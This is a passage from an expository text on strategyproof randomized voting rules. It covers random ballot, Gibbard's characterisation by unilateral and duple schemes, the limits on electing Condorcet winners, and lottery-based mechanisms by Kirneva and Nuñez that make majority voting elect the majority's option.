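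$$\sum_{y \succsim_i x} f(R)(y) \;\ge\; \sum_{y \succsim_i x} f(R_i', R_{-i})(y)$$

for every voter *i*, every ballot $R_i'$, every option *x* and every combination of ballots from the others, where $\succsim_i$ is her true ranking.

Under such a rule, sincere voting is an SD-Nash equilibrium whatever the voters' rankings are, and a sincere voter needs no information about anyone else. The standard is high, because a rule fails if some lie leads to a lottery that is merely incomparable with the sincere one. Brandt objects that a rule can fail this way because of utility functions that hardly anyone has. The weak version of the property rules out only lies whose lotteries strictly dominate the sincere one. Below, "strategyproof" means SD-strategyproof.

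### Why random ballot passes

A voter who names *x* instead of her favourite *t* moves $1/n$ of the probability down her ranking, from *t* to *x*, and changes nothing else. The lottery from her sincere ballot therefore strictly dominates the lottery from naming *x*, whatever the other ballots are. If ballots are full rankings, reordering the lower places has no effect, because the rule uses only the top choice on each ballot.

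The argument still works if some voters are more likely to be drawn than others, as long as these chances don't depend on the ballots. Such a rule is called a random dictatorship. It draws voter *i* with a fixed probability $\beta_i$, where the $\beta_i$ add up to one, and elects that voter's favourite. Random ballot is the case in which the $\beta_i$ are all equal.

The sincere lottery may not dominate if each option's probability is proportional to the square of its votes rather than to the votes themselves. Suppose that, of seven voters, three name *b*, three name *c*, and the last ranks *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c*. If she names *a*, the probabilities of *a*, *b* and *c* are 1/19, 9/19 and 9/19. If she names *b*, they are 0, 16/25 and 9/25. Naming *b* lowers her worst option's chance from about 0.47 to 0.36, so the sincere lottery does not dominate.

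Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that if at least three options can win, the only rule without chance that is immune to lying is a dictatorship, which always elects one fixed voter's favourite among those options.

### Rules that consult one voter or compare two options

Besides random ballot, Gibbard describes another rule with chance that passes. It draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them, using the ballots already cast. This report calls it random-pair majority. A voter who prefers *x* to *y* but ranks *y* higher on her ballot affects the result only if the draw produces *x* and *y* and her vote is decisive, and then she gets *y* instead of *x*.

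A rule that tosses a coin to decide which of these two rules to use is also strategyproof. Any mixture of strategyproof rules with fixed weights is strategyproof, because taking the weighted average of the inequalities in the definition gives an inequality of the same form.

Gibbard's theorem describes everything that one can build in this way. It uses two kinds of building block:

- A **unilateral** scheme depends on the ballot of one fixed voter and ignores the rest. A dictatorship is unilateral. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, give another example, in which the top two options on her ballot win with probability 1/2 each. Swapping these two changes nothing, and bringing in a third option replaces something she likes better.
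- A **duple** scheme can elect only two fixed options. A majority vote between *a* and *b* is one, even if there are ten options on the ballot. So is a rule that elects *a* if two thirds of the voters prefer it to *b*, and elects *b* otherwise.

By the theorem, a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is a mixture, with fixed weights, of strategyproof schemes that are each unilateral or duple. The schemes must be required to be strategyproof because not all unilateral or duple schemes are. For example, a unilateral scheme that elects whichever option the voter ranks last gives her a reason to lie. Random ballot is a mixture of *n* dictatorships with equal weights, and random-pair majority is a mixture of duple schemes, one for each pair of options.

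The theorem for rules without chance follows quickly when voters submit strict rankings. Without chance, every probability is 0 or 1, and a mixture can have these values only if all its parts agree at every profile. The rule is therefore identical to each of its parts, so it is unilateral or duple.

### Excluding options that everyone likes less

An option is Pareto-dominated if there is another option that every voter ranks above it. Electing such an option seems hard to defend, but random-pair majority sometimes does so because the draw may leave out the option that every voter prefers. With at least three options, any strategyproof rule that never gives a Pareto-dominated option a chance of winning must be a random dictatorship. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein.

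A duple scheme for *x* and *y* elects one of them even when every voter prefers some third option *z* to both. Neither should have any chance of winning in that case, so the mixture contains no duple schemes.

Suppose a unilateral part follows voter *k*, who ranks *x* above *y*. If everyone else also ranks *x* above *y*, then *y* is Pareto-dominated and must have probability zero in the mixture, and therefore in this part. Since this part ignores the other ballots, it gives *y* probability zero however the others vote. The same is true of every option that *k* ranks below another, so the part always chooses her favourite and is a dictatorship.

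Unanimity, which looks like a much weaker condition, is enough for the same conclusion. It requires only that an option win for certain when every voter ranks it first. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) notes that random ballot is the only strategyproof rule that satisfies unanimity and treats all voters alike.

One weakness of random dictatorships is that an option has no chance of winning if it is nobody's favourite, even if every voter ranks it second. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give an example with 1,000 voters and 1,001 options, where each voter has a different favourite and all of them rank the remaining option second.

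Gibbard's second corollary states the loss in utilities. Suppose two voters rank *x* ≻ *y* ≻ *z* and *z* ≻ *y* ≻ *x*, and each values *y* at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random ballot gives each voter an expected utility of 0.5, while choosing *y* for certain would give each 0.8. Only an outright dictatorship is strategyproof and avoids such losses for all utilities consistent with the ballots. This is a severe test because the rule uses only the rankings, which would be the same if both voters valued *y* at 0.2 and so preferred random ballot.

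Gibbard called his examples "unattractive" and considered every mixture of unilateral and duple schemes a grossly defective way to make community decisions. But Brandt finds the result much more positive than its counterpart for rules without chance, since random ballot, unlike any dictatorship, treats all voters equally.

### How the proof works

The proof breaks every change of ballot into swaps of neighbouring options. Suppose a voter changes *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* to *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*. Both ballots rank *a* first and have *a*, *b* and *c* in the top three places. If the first ballot is her true ranking, strategyproofness requires that it give these three at least as much total probability as the second does. If the second is her true ranking, it requires the reverse. So the three have the same total probability under both ballots, which means *d* keeps its probability. By the same argument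 *a* keeps its probability too, so the swap can only move probability between *b* and *c*.

Only the total for the top two places can differ. Comparing it in both directions shows that *c* cannot lose probability when the voter moves it up. Therefore, whenever a voter swaps two neighbouring options, a strategyproof rule may change only those two options' probabilities and may not lower the probability of the one that moves up.

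These conditions are also sufficient. A voter can turn her true ranking into any other ballot by moving the new first choice up one place at a time, then the new second choice, and so on. Each swap lifts an option past one she truly prefers, so it can only shift probability from a better option to a worse one, and no sequence of these swaps can help her.

Next, Gibbard shows that the effect of one voter's swap of *x* and *y* depends on the other ballots only through how they rank *x* against *y*. Suppose voter 1 swaps *x* and *y*, while voter 2 swaps some other pair, which may include *x* but not *y*. Voter 2's swap leaves the probability of *y* unchanged, whether or not voter 1 has swapped. So voter 1's swap changes the probability of *y* by the same amount with or without voter 2's swap. Repeating the argument covers every change to the other ballots that keeps their rankings of *x* against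 *y*.

Gibbard then proves that the effect is a sum of two terms. One depends only on the voter's own ballot, and the other only on how all the voters rank *x* against *y*. The coin toss between random ballot and random-pair majority shows the pattern. With three voters and three options, a swap of neighbours moves

- 1/6 of the probability if it changes the top of the voter's ballot, which matters when the coin selects random ballot;
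- another 1/6 if the other two voters disagree about the pair, which matters when the coin selects random-pair majority and the draw produces that pair.

To separate the parts in general, Gibbard takes the smallest effect that a voter's swap can have across all possible ballots of the others. In the example, this is 1/6 for a swap at the top and zero for a swap lower down. These smallest effects define a unilateral scheme for each voter. Any probability that an option keeps even when everyone ranks it last goes into a constant scheme, which also counts as unilateral. The remainder depends only on pairwise comparisons and splits into one duple scheme for each pair of options.

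### Treating all voters and all options alike

Two fairness conditions reduce the possibilities further. A rule is anonymous if the result stays the same when voters swap ballots, and neutral if renaming the options only renames them in the result. Salvador Barberà proved that the strategyproof rules with both properties are exactly the mixtures of two types of scheme, which Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen describe as simple lotteries.

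A point voting scheme draws one ballot uniformly at random and elects the option in place *k* on it with probability $a_k$. These probabilities must satisfy $a_1 \ge a_2 \ge \dots \ge a_m \ge 0$ and add up to one. If a lower place had a higher probability than the places above it, a voter would have a reason to rank a better option lower.

A supporting size scheme draws two options, each pair with equal probability, and elects *x* over *y* with a probability $b_k$ that depends only on the number *k* of voters who rank *x* above *y*. This probability must not fall as *k* rises, and $b_k + b_{n-k} = 1$, so that one of the two always wins. With *m* options, the overall probability of *x* is

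$$p(x) = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{y \ne x} b_{n_{xy}},$$

where $n_{xy}$ is the number of voters who rank *x* above *y*.

The five voters from the beginning provide an example. Three rank *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* and two rank *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *a*.

| Rule | Type | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot: places worth 1, 0, 0 | point voting | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Top two: places worth 1/2, 1/2, 0 | point voting | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
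| Borda points: places worth 2/3, 1/3, 0 | both | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Random-pair majority | supporting size | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

The rule that makes probabilities proportional to Borda points belongs to both types. We can implement it by drawing a ballot and electing its first choice with probability 2/3 and its second with probability 1/3, or by drawing two options and a voter and electing whichever of the two the voter prefers. For *a*, the pairwise version gives $\tfrac13(\tfrac35+\tfrac35) = 0.40$, the same as the ballot version.

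By contrast, voters can manipulate a rule that elects the option with the most Borda points. Here *b* wins with 7 points to 6 for *a* and 2 for *c*. If one of the three supporters of *a* moves *b* to the bottom of her ballot, *a* and *b* tie at 6, and she gets a coin toss between *a* and *b* instead of *b* for certain. If each option's probability of winning is instead proportional to its points, the same lie moves 1/15 of the probability from *b* to *c*, which can only hurt her because she prefers *b* to *c*.

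### Why no such rule always elects a Condorcet winner

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other in pairwise majority votes. Many theorists think a voting rule should elect it for certain whenever there is one. No strategyproof rule can do so when there are at least three options and three voters.

To see why, take the three voters from the plurality example. Lederer uses their rankings, with voter 1's change of ballot, to illustrate manipulation. Two voters prefer *a* to *b*, two prefer *b* to *c* and two prefer *c* to *a*, so there is no Condorcet winner. But each voter can create one by swapping her top two options.

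| Voter | True ranking | Other ballot | Condorcet winner after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*, *b*, *c* | *b*, *a*, *c* | *b* |
| 2 | *b*, *c*, *a* | *c*, *b*, *a* | *c* |
| 3 | *c*, *a*, *b* | *a*, *c*, *b* | *a* |

The rule must give at least one option a positive probability under the true rankings, and that option is some voter's last choice. If it is *c*, voter 1 can swap *a* and *b* and get *b* for certain. This raises her chance of getting *b* or better to 1, so the sincere lottery doesn't dominate the one she gets by lying. Voter 2 can do the same if *a* has a positive probability, and voter 3 can if *b* does.

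The profile also works in larger elections. Added pairs of voters with opposite rankings cancel out in every majority vote, and extra options don't affect the argument if the original three voters rank them below *a*, *b* and *c*.

The lie need not benefit every voter with that ranking. If the rule gives each option probability 1/3 at the true rankings, voter 1 faces the same choice as under plurality, between a three-way tie and *b* for certain, and lying raises her expected utility only if her $u(b)$ is above 1/2.

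### How much can a strategyproof rule guarantee?

Brandt and colleagues prove that, with *m* options and at least three voters, no strategyproof rule can guarantee that a Condorcet winner is elected with probability above 2/*m*. This limit is 2/3 with three options and only 1/5 with ten. Random-pair majority achieves it, because a Condorcet winner is in the drawn pair with probability 2/*m* and then wins the vote.

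The proof that no rule does better first averages a rule over all ways of renaming the voters and the options. The result is anonymous and neutral and has the same guarantee, so only Barberà's two types need checking. A supporting size scheme can never elect an option outside the drawn pair, which gives the limit of 2/*m*. For point voting, the proof uses profiles in which at least half the options could each become the Condorcet winner if the voters reordered only the other options. Such a reordering doesn't change the option's own probability, so each of these options must already have at least the guaranteed probability. Since there are at least *m*/2 of them, the guarantee cannot exceed 2/*m*.

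The tradeoff is that random-pair majority is more likely to elect Pareto-dominated options. The next table applies the formulas to four options and five voters.

| Rule | Lowest probability of a Condorcet winner | Highest probability of a Pareto-dominated option |
|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 0 | 0 |
| Draw an option and ignore the ballots | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Borda points | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Random-pair majority | 0.50 | 0.33 |

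Random ballot gives a Condorcet winner no chance if nobody ranks it first. The other two rules that use the ballots can elect a Pareto-dominated option more often than a blind draw would. For example, an option that everyone ranks second, behind the same favourite, wins a third of the time under both rules.

A strategyproof rule that gives Pareto-dominated options only a small chance is still close to random dictatorship. If there are $m$ options and the rule keeps the chance of a Pareto-dominated option at or below $(1-\varepsilon)/m$, then the rule is a mixture that puts a weight of at least $\varepsilon$ on a random dictatorship. With four options and a ceiling of 5%, that weight is at least 80%.

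The two goals also conflict directly. With $m \geq 4$ options and at least five voters, a strategyproof rule that guarantees a Condorcet winner probability $\alpha$ must sometimes give a Pareto-dominated option at least $\frac{m-2}{m-1}\alpha$. With four options and a guarantee of 0.3, that minimum is 0.2. A rule that uses random-pair majority 60% of the time and random ballot otherwise meets both figures exactly. Brandt and colleagues prove that, among anonymous and neutral strategyproof rules, only mixtures of these two meet this bound exactly.

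With at least three options and three voters, no strategyproof rule can guarantee that an option wins when all voters but one rank it first, a result that Lederer takes from Jean-Pierre Benoît. A rule with this guarantee would satisfy unanimity, so by the random dictatorship theorem it would be a random dictatorship. Some voter's ballot would then have positive weight, and her favourite could win even if all the other voters ranked another option first.

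Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen ask what fraction of the highest possible total utility a strategyproof rule achieves in the worst case, with each voter's utilities scaled from 0 for her worst option to 1 for her best. With three options and many voters, random ballot and random-pair majority each achieve about half. The best strategyproof rule that uses only rankings achieves between 0.616 and 0.641.

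As the number of options $m$ grows, the best guarantee falls to zero at least as fast as a constant times $m^{-2/3}$. One of their better rules for many options elects a random option three quarters of the time, regardless of the ballots. Otherwise it draws a ballot and picks at random from about the top $\sqrt{m}$ options on it. Such guarantees describe the worst case and depend on the convention that every voter's utilities span the same range.

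### Profiles that always have a Condorcet winner

The proof uses a cycle, so one way around it is to consider only profiles without cycles. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, Lederer and Tausch, 2023) studies the set of all profiles that have a Condorcet winner. With an odd number of voters, electing this winner is strategyproof within the set. Suppose *x* wins when a voter is sincere, but she prefers *y*. Then *y* loses to *x* even with her support, so no other ballot of hers can make *y* beat *x*.

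They also prove that there is little else to choose from. Among rules that can elect each option for certain at some profile, the strategyproof ones are exactly the mixtures of the Condorcet rule and a random dictatorship. (For an even number of voters, a similar result holds if a fixed ranking breaks majority ties.)

Adding a single profile with a cycle can eliminate the Condorcet rule from the mixture. Suppose the rule has weight $\gamma$. In the added profile, every option *x* loses a majority vote to some option *y*. Let the voters in that majority move *y* to the top of their ballots, so that *y* becomes the Condorcet winner. No voter has moved *x* past another option, so if a chain of neighbour swaps within the permitted profiles leads from one profile to the other without moving *x*, its probability stays the same. After the change, *x* gets probability only from the random dictatorship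 part, so the same was true before. Since this holds for every option, the probabilities in the added profile add up to $1-\gamma$. They must add up to 1, so $\gamma$ is zero.

The result is of practical interest because real elections usually have a Condorcet winner, according to studies that the three authors cite. An odd number of voters always produces one if the options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. However, the guarantee covers only lies that lead to another profile in the set. A voter who can submit any ranking may be able to create a cycle, and whether this helps her depends on how the rule handles cycles.

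### Ballots that report more, and rules that return sets

Letting voters report utilities instead of rankings doesn't help. Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished paper that, with at least three options, the only rules that satisfy unanimity and never reward a voter for misreporting her utilities are random dictatorships. These use only each voter's favourite, so they can't elect a shared second choice when everyone values it highly and draw a ballot only when nobody does.

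Dutta and colleagues give a simpler proof, which begins with two voters. Let voter 1's favourite be *x* and voter 2's be *y*, and suppose voter 2 finds *x* almost as good as *y*. She can get *x* for certain by claiming that it is her favourite too, since unanimity then applies. The sincere lottery must therefore be at least as good for her as *x*, so it must put almost all its probability on *x* and *y*. The proof then shows that the split between the two is the same for every pair of options, so each voter has a fixed weight. They extend the result to more voters by induction, treating two voters as one.

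The proof works only if voters can be arbitrarily close to indifference. If unequal utilities must differ by at least some minimum amount, other rules can also make a sincere ballot best whatever the other voters do. But as that minimum shrinks to zero, any convergent sequence of such rules approaches a random dictatorship.

Dropping unanimity also makes room for rules that use utilities. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use one by Feige and Tennenholtz for three options. It draws a ballot on which the second choice has a reported utility *r*, and elects the first, second and third choices with probabilities $(4-r^2)/6$, $(1+2r)/6$ and $(1-r)^2/6$. If the voter's true value is *s*, her expected utility when the rule draws her ballot is

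$$\frac{4 + s + s^2 - (r-s)^2}{6},$$

which is highest when she reports $r=s$. Her last choice can win even if everyone agrees that it is worst, so the rule violates unanimity. Even so, a mixture of this rule and random ballot guarantees more than 0.660 of the highest total utility, which is better than any strategyproof rule based on rankings can do.

Gibbard's theorem assumes that voters rank options strictly, and it fails if they may be indifferent. A serial dictatorship, in which one voter narrows the options down to her favourites and a second voter chooses among those, is then strategyproof but is neither unilateral nor duple, nor a mixture of such schemes. It reduces to a dictatorship when there are no ties. Drawing the order of the voters at random extends random ballot to rankings with ties. But according to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*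 (2015), no extension of random ballot is both strategyproof and efficient, where efficiency means that no other lottery is better for some voters and worse for none.

A rule may also return a shortlist, from which a later procedure picks the winner. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan, 2026) studies rules that draw the shortlist at random. Voters value a shortlist by the expected utility of the final choice from it, and they compare lotteries over shortlists by stochastic dominance. If voters may hold different beliefs about how likely each option on the shortlist is to win, the only unanimous and strategyproof rules are again random dictatorships, which always return a shortlist of one option.

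If everyone expects an equal draw from the list, more rules are strategyproof. One kind draws a pair of voters with fixed probabilities and puts both their favourites on the list. After the equal draw, each option has the same overall chance as under some random dictatorship. Karmokar and colleagues find that these pair rules are the only strategyproof ones when there are up to three voters or at least four options. With exactly three options and at least four voters, they find further strategyproof rules that are not mixtures of strategyproof rules that don't use chance.

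## How can a lottery that is never held make majority voting elect the majority's option?

Five people choose between *a* and *b* by vote. Voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer *a*, while voters 4 and 5 prefer *b*. If all five vote for *b* under plain majority rule, nobody can change the result alone, so the votes are a Nash equilibrium even though a majority prefers *a*. Sincere voting is also an equilibrium, and it elects *a*.

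Kirneva and Nuñez (2023), in *Legitimacy of collective decisions*, design procedures for two options that keep the good equilibrium and remove the bad one. Under their rules, if voters behave in certain ways, a lottery decides between the options. This prospect gives supporters of *a* a reason to stop voting for *b*, and once they do, no lottery is held.

### Why one good equilibrium is not enough

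A social choice rule assigns a winner, or a set of acceptable winners, to every combination of preferences. A designer who doesn't know the voters' preferences can only set up a game for them to play. The game implements the rule if, for every combination of preferences, the game's equilibrium outcomes are exactly the outcomes that the rule selects.

Plain majority voting fails this test because it has equilibria like the unanimous vote for *b*. It is strategyproof, which means only that a sincere ballot is always a best reply. When the vote is lopsided, an insincere ballot is also a best reply.

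Kirneva and Nuñez acknowledge a common belief that such votes are rare, because they require people to vote for the option they like less. They find it more credible that the majority's option loses because of low turnout, since everyone who votes can then vote sincerely. Many assemblies therefore set a quorum, a minimum turnout below which the vote doesn't count, but a minority that prefers the status quo can stay away to keep turnout below the quorum.

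Another remedy is a roll call, in which people vote one after another and hear the earlier votes. If everyone must vote and reasons correctly about those who come later, the majority's option wins. With $2p+1$ voters this takes between $p+1$ and $2p+1$ steps. The evidence on how well roll calls work is mixed. Kirneva and Nuñez cite an experiment by Bolle and Otto in which sequential and simultaneous voting gave similar results. They also cite a study of the US Senate by Spenkuch, Montagnes and Magleby, in which early voters tended to depart from their party's position and leave later voters to secure the result.

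Siyang Xiong proved in 2021 that dictatorships are the only rules a procedure can implement if people vote simultaneously between two options and an extra vote for an option never turns it from a winner into a loser. To implement majority rule, a procedure must therefore include something besides a single round of votes.

### Majority voting with random checks

Kirneva and Nuñez add a second stage to the vote. They first called the procedure majority voting with random checks, and renamed the checks "confirmations" in the 2023 version. With $n = 2p+1$ voters, the procedure works as follows.

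1. Everyone votes for *a* or *b* at the same time. The option with more votes is the provisional winner.
2. A random draw picks $p+1$ voters and puts them in order. One after another, these checkers accept or reject the provisional winner. As soon as one of them accepts, it wins and the procedure ends.
3. If all $p+1$ checkers reject it, random ballot decides, using the votes from the first step.

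With five voters there are three checkers. Suppose again that all five vote for *b*. The checkers' answers make no difference, because every ballot names *b*.

Now let voter 1 switch to *a*, so that *b* leads by four votes to one. If voter 4 or voter 5 is a checker, at least one checker will accept *b*. Only one of the ten equally likely groups of three checkers excludes both, the group of voters 1, 2 and 3. They all reject *b*, because *a* then has a 1/5 chance under random ballot and would have none if *b* were accepted. Voter 1's switch therefore raises the total probability of *a* from 0 to 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/50. This is a strict improvement for her under SD, so the unanimous vote for *b* is no longer an equilibrium.

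If voter 2 also switches, the probability of *a* rises to 1/10 × 2/5 = 1/25. If voter 3 also switches, *a* leads three votes to two. Any three checkers then include at least one supporter of *a*, who makes sure that it wins.

### Why every equilibrium elects the majority's option

The proof uses subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each voter's plan is a best reply from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. Nash equilibrium would not be enough. If all five vote for *b* and plan to accept any provisional winner, voter 1 gains nothing by switching, since some other checker will accept *b*. Subgame perfection excludes this plan because a supporter of *a* who is the last checker would not want to accept *b*.

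Let *x* be the provisional winner after a vote that was not unanimous. The last checker answers only if all the others have rejected *x*. Accepting gives *x* for certain, while rejecting gives a lottery in which both options have a chance. By SD, she accepts *x* if she prefers it and rejects it otherwise. An earlier checker faces the same choice if no later checker prefers *x*. If a later checker does prefer it, *x* will win whatever the earlier one answers. So *x* wins if at least one checker prefers it, and random ballot decides if none does.

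Suppose that at least $p+1$ voters prefer *a*. If *a* is the provisional winner, it is certain to win, because at most $p$ voters prefer *b*, too few to fill all $p+1$ places.

It remains to exclude equilibria in which *b* is the provisional winner. Let $k \le p$ be the number of votes for *a*, and let $q$ be the probability that all the checkers prefer *a*. This probability is positive because enough voters prefer *a* to fill the places. Option *a* can win only if the draw produces such a group and random ballot then picks one of its $k$ votes, so its total probability is

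$$q \cdot \frac{k}{n}.$$

Since more than $k$ voters prefer *a*, at least one of them has voted for *b*. If she switches, either *a* becomes the provisional winner and wins for certain, or its probability of winning rises to $q(k+1)/n$. Either change is strictly better for her under SD, so the original votes were not part of an equilibrium.

Hence, in every equilibrium, *a* receives at least $p+1$ votes and some checker accepts it, so the lottery in the rules is never held. An equilibrium exists because, if everyone votes sincerely, supporters of *a* get what they want and supporters of *b* cannot prevent it.

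The number of checkers has to be exactly $p+1$. With four checkers among the five voters, at least one would always support *b* and accept it, so voter 1 would gain nothing from her switch. With two checkers, her gain would triple to 3/10 × 1/5 = 0.06. But even if everyone voted sincerely, both checkers would support *b* with probability 1/10, and random ballot would then elect *b* with probability 2/5, so the minority's option would win 4% of the time.

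Kirneva and Nuñez adapt the number of checkers to supermajority rules in the same way. Suppose a new policy needs the support of four of the five voters. There are four checkers if the status quo is the provisional winner and two if the new policy is. Each number is the smallest that guarantees the checkers include a supporter of the provisional winner whenever that option should win under the rule.

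### Voters who are uncertain and voters who stay at home

The proof so far assumes that everyone knows everyone's preferences. Kirneva and Nuñez extend the result to voters who know only their own preferences. Roughly, each voter must think it possible that the others are evenly split, and also possible that there is an opponent among the later checkers. A checker who is unsure about the later ones then has a strict incentive to answer truthfully, since her answer may decide the result.

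In the first stage, a supporter of *a* never does better by voting for *b*. She could be indifferent only if the majority's option always led among the other votes, whatever the voters' preferences. Suppose it did, and compare two cases that differ only in one other voter's preference, which determines the majority's option. Everyone else votes the same way in both cases because they know only their own preferences, so this voter must vote for *a* when he prefers *a* and for *b* when he prefers *b*. The same argument applies to each of the other voters, so they all vote sincerely. But then they may split evenly, in which case neither option leads and her ballot determines the provisional winner. She therefore strictly prefers to vote for *a*.

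To allow abstention, Kirneva and Nuñez compute the shares in the final lottery from the ballots cast and settle a tied vote by a coin toss. They draw the checkers from the whole electorate, including people who did not vote. Suppose only voters 4 and 5 turn out, and both vote for *b*. Voter 1 would gain nothing by voting for *a* under plain majority rule, but under random checks her vote gives *a* a probability of 1/10 × 1/3 = 1/30.

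Low turnout can be an equilibrium, but only if the majority's option wins. If two supporters of *a* vote for it and everyone else abstains, no supporter of *b* can change the result alone, because one more vote still leaves *a* ahead by two to one, and a checker who prefers *a* will accept it. Kirneva and Nuñez conclude that a quorum is unnecessary, since two votes can be enough to elect the majority's option.

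### Nominating other voters

Bloc formation, their other procedure, has only one stage. Each of the $2p+1$ voters votes for an option and nominates $p$ other voters. A bloc is a group of at least $p+1$ voters who all vote for the same option and nominate only members of the group. If there is a bloc, its option wins. Two blocs can never support different options, because any two groups of that size share a member.

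If there is no bloc, a lottery decides. Each voter's weight is her share of all the nominations, and an option's probability of winning is the total weight of the people who voted for it.

Take the same five voters, all voting for *b*, with these nominations:

- voter 1 nominates 4 and 5
- voter 2 nominates 1 and 3
- voter 3 nominates 1 and 2
- voter 4 nominates 1 and 5
- voter 5 nominates 1 and 4

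Voters 1, 4 and 5 form a bloc, and so do all five voters together. If voter 1 votes for *a* instead, neither group is a bloc any more, because every other voter has nominated her. She has four of the ten nominations, so the probability of *a* rises from 0 to 0.4.

Somebody can always do this when a bloc supports the minority's option. Whenever there are blocs, there is a smallest one, contained in all the others, whose members are all linked by chains of nominations. Anyone in a larger bloc but outside the smallest one must nominate at least one of the smallest bloc's members, because fewer than $p$ other voters are outside it. So a chain of nominations leads from every member of every bloc to every member of the smallest one. If any member of the smallest bloc withdraws her vote, no bloc remains. The smallest bloc has at least $p+1$ members, so one of them prefers the majority's option.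 She has received at least one nomination, and her switch gives that option a positive probability.

No equilibrium ends in the lottery either. Anyone with a positive weight votes sincerely, because her vote affects the probabilities, and everyone nominates as many people who vote for her preferred option as she can. If every supporter of *a* voted for *a*, they would therefore nominate one another and form a bloc. So there must be a supporter of *a* who votes for *b* and whom nobody has nominated. A supporter of *b* has at most $p-1$ allies to nominate, so she must have used at least one nomination on somebody who votes for *a*. She can raise the probability of *b* by nominating the supporter of *a* who votes for *b* instead.

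### Voting a second time

An earlier version of the work also contains a verification mechanism, which the 2023 version drops. After a simultaneous vote, everyone says whether she ratifies the result. If anyone refuses, all the voters vote again, one after another. An option wins if at least $p+1$ people have voted for it both times. Otherwise there is usually a lottery. If $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the numbers of votes in the first round and $t_a$ and $t_b$ those in the second, the formula that Kirneva and Nuñez give for the probability of *a* simplifies to

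$$\frac{t_a s_a^2}{t_a s_a^2 + t_b s_b^2}.$$

One can show, by working backwards from the last voter, that the second round always has the same result as if everyone voted sincerely. In the five-voter example, that result is three votes for *a* and two for *b*. If only voter 1 chose *a* in the first round, *a* wins with probability 3/(3 + 32) = 3/35, or about 0.09. So supporters of *a* will refuse to ratify *b*, and voter 1 has a reason to switch from the unanimous vote for *b*. In equilibrium the majority's option always wins, and the second round may not be necessary, but if it takes place, the whole procedure takes more steps than there are voters.

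### Is a gain of 1/50 enough?

Any gain counts under SD, however small, so a sceptic may doubt that anybody would change her vote for a gain of 1/50, or even work out that it exists. The next table shows the probability of *a* in the five-voter example as *a*'s supporters switch from *b* one by one.

| Supporters of *a* who vote for it | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
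| Random checks | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Verification | 0 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 1 |

Under random checks, the voter who completes the majority gains 0.96, but plain majority rule already gives her a strong reason to switch. The lottery adds a small gain for those who switch before her, and this gain shrinks very quickly as the electorate grows. The table below gives the gain from the first switch away from a unanimous vote for *b*, when the supporters of *a* have a majority of one.

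| Voters | Random checks | Verification | Bloc formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 12 | at least 1 in 10 |
| 21 | 1 in 7.4 million | 1 in 365 | at least 1 in 210 |
| 101 | 1 in 2 × 10³¹ | 1 in 9,800 | at least 1 in 5,050 |

With random checks, almost all of the decline comes from the requirement that none of the $p+1$ checkers drawn supports *b*. The gain is much larger with a larger majority, about 1 in 5,400 if 15 of the 21 voters prefer *a*. Bloc formation keeps the incentive much larger, but with 101 voters, each would have to nominate 50 others.

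SD also cannot settle whether a voter will switch if switching has any drawback for her. Suppose voter 1 expects her colleagues to resent a vote against *b*. She must compare *b* without resentment to a 1/50 chance of *a* with resentment and a 49/50 chance of *b* with resentment. Even if she ranks *a* with resentment above *b* without it, neither lottery dominates the other. She will switch only if the resentment lowers her utility by less than 1/50 of the utility gap between *a* and *b*. Otherwise, the unanimous vote for *b* can persist. The organisers can reduce this problem by publishing only the vote totals, since the procedure still works when they do.

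A loss of utility from going to vote is a bigger problem, because it removes the guarantee even if it is far below 1/50. Let the utility gap between *a* and *b* be 1 for all five voters, and let casting a first-stage ballot reduce each voter's utility by the same amount, which is positive but below 1/2. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which *a* was certain to win. The supporters of *b* would then stay at home to avoid the loss. With no opposition, one vote for *a* would be enough, so its other supporters would stay at home too. But against a single vote, a supporter of *b* could force a tie by turning out and gain 1/2, which is more than the loss from voting. So *b* has some chance of winning in every equilibrium. This shows that the theorem no longer holds, but not that random checks are worse than plain majority voting, since the same reasoning applies there.

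This limits the practical value of the result. If everyone must vote, switching a vote may take no effort and 1/50 may be enough, but few people expect a majority to vote against its preference. If voting is voluntary, low turnout can easily let the wrong option win, but voting usually takes some effort.

Mistakes are less of a threat. Suppose each checker gives the wrong answer with probability 0.1. After voter 1's switch, a supporter of *b* may now reject *b* by accident, so the lottery becomes more likely and her gain rises from 0.02 to about 0.025. But if everyone votes sincerely, all three checkers will sometimes reject *a*, and *b* then wins about 1.2% of the time. Mistakes in the first vote help even without checks. If all five intend to vote for *b* and each of the other four picks *a* by accident with probability 0.1, the chance that voter 1 is decisive under plain majority rule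 is about 0.049, more than twice the incentive from the lottery.

No experiment has settled how people would use these procedures. Kirneva and Nuñez leave the comparison with ordinary voting to future research.

### Vetoes for three or more options

With three or more options, a small change in the probabilities may produce a lottery that stochastic dominance can't rank against the original, so the argument for random checks doesn't carry over directly. Kirneva and Núñez (2021), in *Voting by Simultaneous Vetoes*, avoid this problem by letting voters veto options. If there are $m$ options, the voters have $m-1$ vetoes in total and cast them all at the same time. The winner is then drawn uniformly at random from the remaining options.

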